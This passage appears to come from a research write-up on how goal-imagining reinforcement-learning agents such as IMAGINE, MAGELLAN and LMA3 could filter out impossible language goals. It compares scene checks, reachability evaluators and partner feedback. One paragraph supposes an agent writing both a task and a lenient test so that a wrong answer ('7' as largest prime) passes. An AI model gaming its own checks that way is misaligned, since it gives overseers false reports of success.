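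This is strong evidence that learning progress can filter out impossible goals when the agent receives accurate outcomes. It doesn't show what would happen with a learned judge, because Little-Zoo's rules determined every success. With a learned judge, MAGELLAN's predictor would learn to predict the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Because the predictor generalises, false successes on "grow lamp" might also raise its estimate for "grow sofa". Researchers could test this by replacing the success signal with a learned judge while recording the true outcomes.

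### Proposing goals that suit the scene

An agent can also avoid some impossible goals by looking at the scene before it chooses. Little-Zoo shows how much this could achieve. Gaven and colleagues build each goal from a verb ("grasp" or "grow"), a target and four objects in the scene, with 25 possibilities for the target and for each object. That gives 2 × 25⁵, or 19.5 million, combinations. The target is in the scene in

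1 − (24/25)⁴ = 15%

of them. Counting the combinations that also contain the necessary water, plants and herbivores gives the following shares.

| Goals | Share of the full space | Achievable |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 8% |
| Target is in the scene | 15% | 52% |
| "Grasp" goals with the target in the scene | 7.5% | 100% |
| "Grow" goals with the target in the scene | 7.5% | 4% |

Checking whether the target is present would raise the share of achievable goals from 8% to 52% without discarding any achievable ones. But nearly all the "grow" goals that pass this check are still impossible. To remove those, the agent would need to know that furniture doesn't grow, that plants need water and that carnivores need herbivores.

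Colas and colleagues mention generating goals from the initial scene as future work for IMAGINE. This would help less there, because the partner already arranges the scene around the announced goal. If anything, a scene with a lamp and some water would suggest the impossible goal "grow red lamp".

The check could be more useful in hindsight replay, where the named object is often missing. Only about 3% of scenes with three random objects contain a red lamp. If the agent never paired "grow red lamp" with a scene that had no red lamp, it would avoid most cases where the reward function could mistake a watered lion for a lamp. The agent would need to reliably connect words to object types, which it could perhaps learn from descriptions such as "grasp red lamp".

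LMA3 bases its goals on past experience. Its goal generator, which combines mastered goals into larger ones, starts after 4,000 episodes. Its prompt contains the trajectory from the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has reached. Colas and colleagues keep the kitchen the same in every episode partly so that this trajectory gives the model accurate information about the next one.

This should prevent most requests that involve missing objects, although Colas and colleagues don't report how many of the proposed goals were achievable. Steps that work separately may not work together. For example, an agent that has eaten the red apple can't then slice it, and a long sequence of steps may not fit within the 25 actions each episode allows.

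The larger goals also lacked variety. Nearly all were recipes with different ingredients or themes. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the kitchen, but a generator that builds only on what the agent has already done may also tend to produce similar goals.

A pretrained model could also use general knowledge to reject "grow red lamp". This would probably work in Playground, but ordinary expectations don't always match what an environment allows. LMA3 agents discovered goals such as packing potatoes and apples in the dishwasher, which a common-sense filter might reject even though the kitchen allows it.

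### Predicting whether the agent can reach a goal

Research on planning offers a more direct check. Some planning agents use a generative model to propose targets, which are intermediate states to try to reach on the way to a goal, but the model sometimes proposes states the agent can't reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) adds an evaluator that estimates whether the agent can reach each target, so the agent can reject targets it probably can't reach before acting on them.

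In one example game, the agent must collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. Some hallucinated targets are permanently impossible because they don't belong to the game, such as a picture with no agent in it. Others are impossible only from the current state. For example, the agent can't put the sword down once it has picked it up, so it can no longer reach a target state without the sword. The first kind corresponds roughly to growing a lamp, and the second to growing a lion when there is no water.

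The evaluator learns D(s, g), the number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to target g. After each step to a new state s′, it updates

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

with D(s′, g) = 0 if s′ satisfies the target and infinity if the episode ends without reaching it. For an impossible target, the estimate therefore keeps rising. The evaluator actually learns a distribution over the number of steps, from which the agent can read the probability of reaching the target within a given time.

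Ordinary hindsight replay uses targets that the agent has reached, so an evaluator trained only on those targets never encounters hallucinated ones. Zhao and colleagues replace some of the targets in stored transitions with new proposals from the generative model, and others with states from different episodes. A function called h determines whether a state satisfies a target, so no person has to label these examples.

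For one agent, about 3% of its proposed targets were permanently impossible and 5% were impossible from the current state. The agent based its plans on hallucinated targets significantly less often when it used the evaluator, and it performed better on unfamiliar tasks. Zhao and colleagues found similar benefits for other kinds of planning agents. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same strategy and describes the evaluator as a firewall.

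The training method could carry over to language goals, since an agent could pair its imagined sentences with stored transitions in the same way. But h would then be the judge, so the evaluator would inherit the judge's mistakes. If the judge approved "grow red lamp" whenever a red lion grew, the evaluator would learn that the agent could grow a lamp in the number of steps it takes to water the lion.

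Zhao and colleagues prove that, when a target covers several states, removing the unreachable ones doesn't change the chance of reaching it. A target is therefore impossible only if every state it covers is unreachable. "Grow red lamp" should cover only states in which a red lamp has grown, and the agent can't reach any of them. A faulty judge adds other states to that set, and the goal counts as possible if even one of them is reachable.

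Even with a perfect judge, the evaluator estimates whether the agent can reach a goal with its current policy, rather than whether the goal is possible. That suits a planner looking for its next step, but an autotelic agent also needs goals that it can't yet achieve. If the agent had never managed to grow a tree, the evaluator might reject "grow red tree" as firmly as "grow red lamp". Zhao and colleagues tested only targets made of states, not goals in language.

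Gaven and colleagues suggest computer code as another promising source of goals. A program can test whether code works, which removes the need for a learned judge, but an agent that writes both the task and the test can still produce false successes. For example, it might set itself the goal of finding the largest prime number, which doesn't exist, and write a test that checks only whether the answer is prime, so that 7 would pass.

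In IMAGINE, a simpler option is for the partner to reject impossible goals, because the agent already announces each goal to it. If the agent announced that it would grow a lamp, for example, the partner could reply that lamps don't grow. The partner would need to answer only once for each of the 136 imagined sentences, but it would have to know what is possible in the environment, and the agent would depend on it more.

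### What a filter might remove by mistake

The strictest filter allows only goals that someone has already seen the agent achieve. The agent in *A Song of Ice and Fire* works this way, choosing from goals that its partner has reported. This rules out impossible goals if the reports are accurate, but it also rules out every never-described goal. For IMAGINE, this filter would mean turning imagination off and losing the gain on the test goals.

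Removing some achievable goals at random may do little harm, since the low-coverage version of IMAGINE still showed a significant gain. But a learned filter is unlikely to make random mistakes. If it treats similar goals alike, it may drop a whole family of them. Of IMAGINE's 56 achievable imagined goals, 44 are about growing plants or living things, and losing all 44 would remove most of the reason for imagining goals.

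MAGELLAN made a small mistake of this kind. Its predictor grouped a few achievable "grow carnivore" goals with the impossible ones, probably because the agent hadn't fully mastered them. In a variant where the policy and the predictor shared more of their weights, the agent never mastered these goals, and the predictor classified them as impossible. Hard and impossible goals both produce failures at first, and an agent that stops trying a goal gets no evidence about which kind it is.

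An agent that still chooses some goals evenly can correct such mistakes, but only slowly. If IMAGINE chose a fifth of its imagined goals this way, a wrongly dropped goal would get about 0.44 attempts per epoch instead of 2.2. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the first success would take about 23 epochs on average, compared with 4.5 without the filter.

Those occasional attempts would also preserve some of the exploration that impossible goals prompt, such as carrying water to furniture. It is unclear how much of it is worth preserving, since agents with the oracle generator did as well on the test goals without it. Such exploration would matter more in an environment where some apparently impossible goals were achievable.
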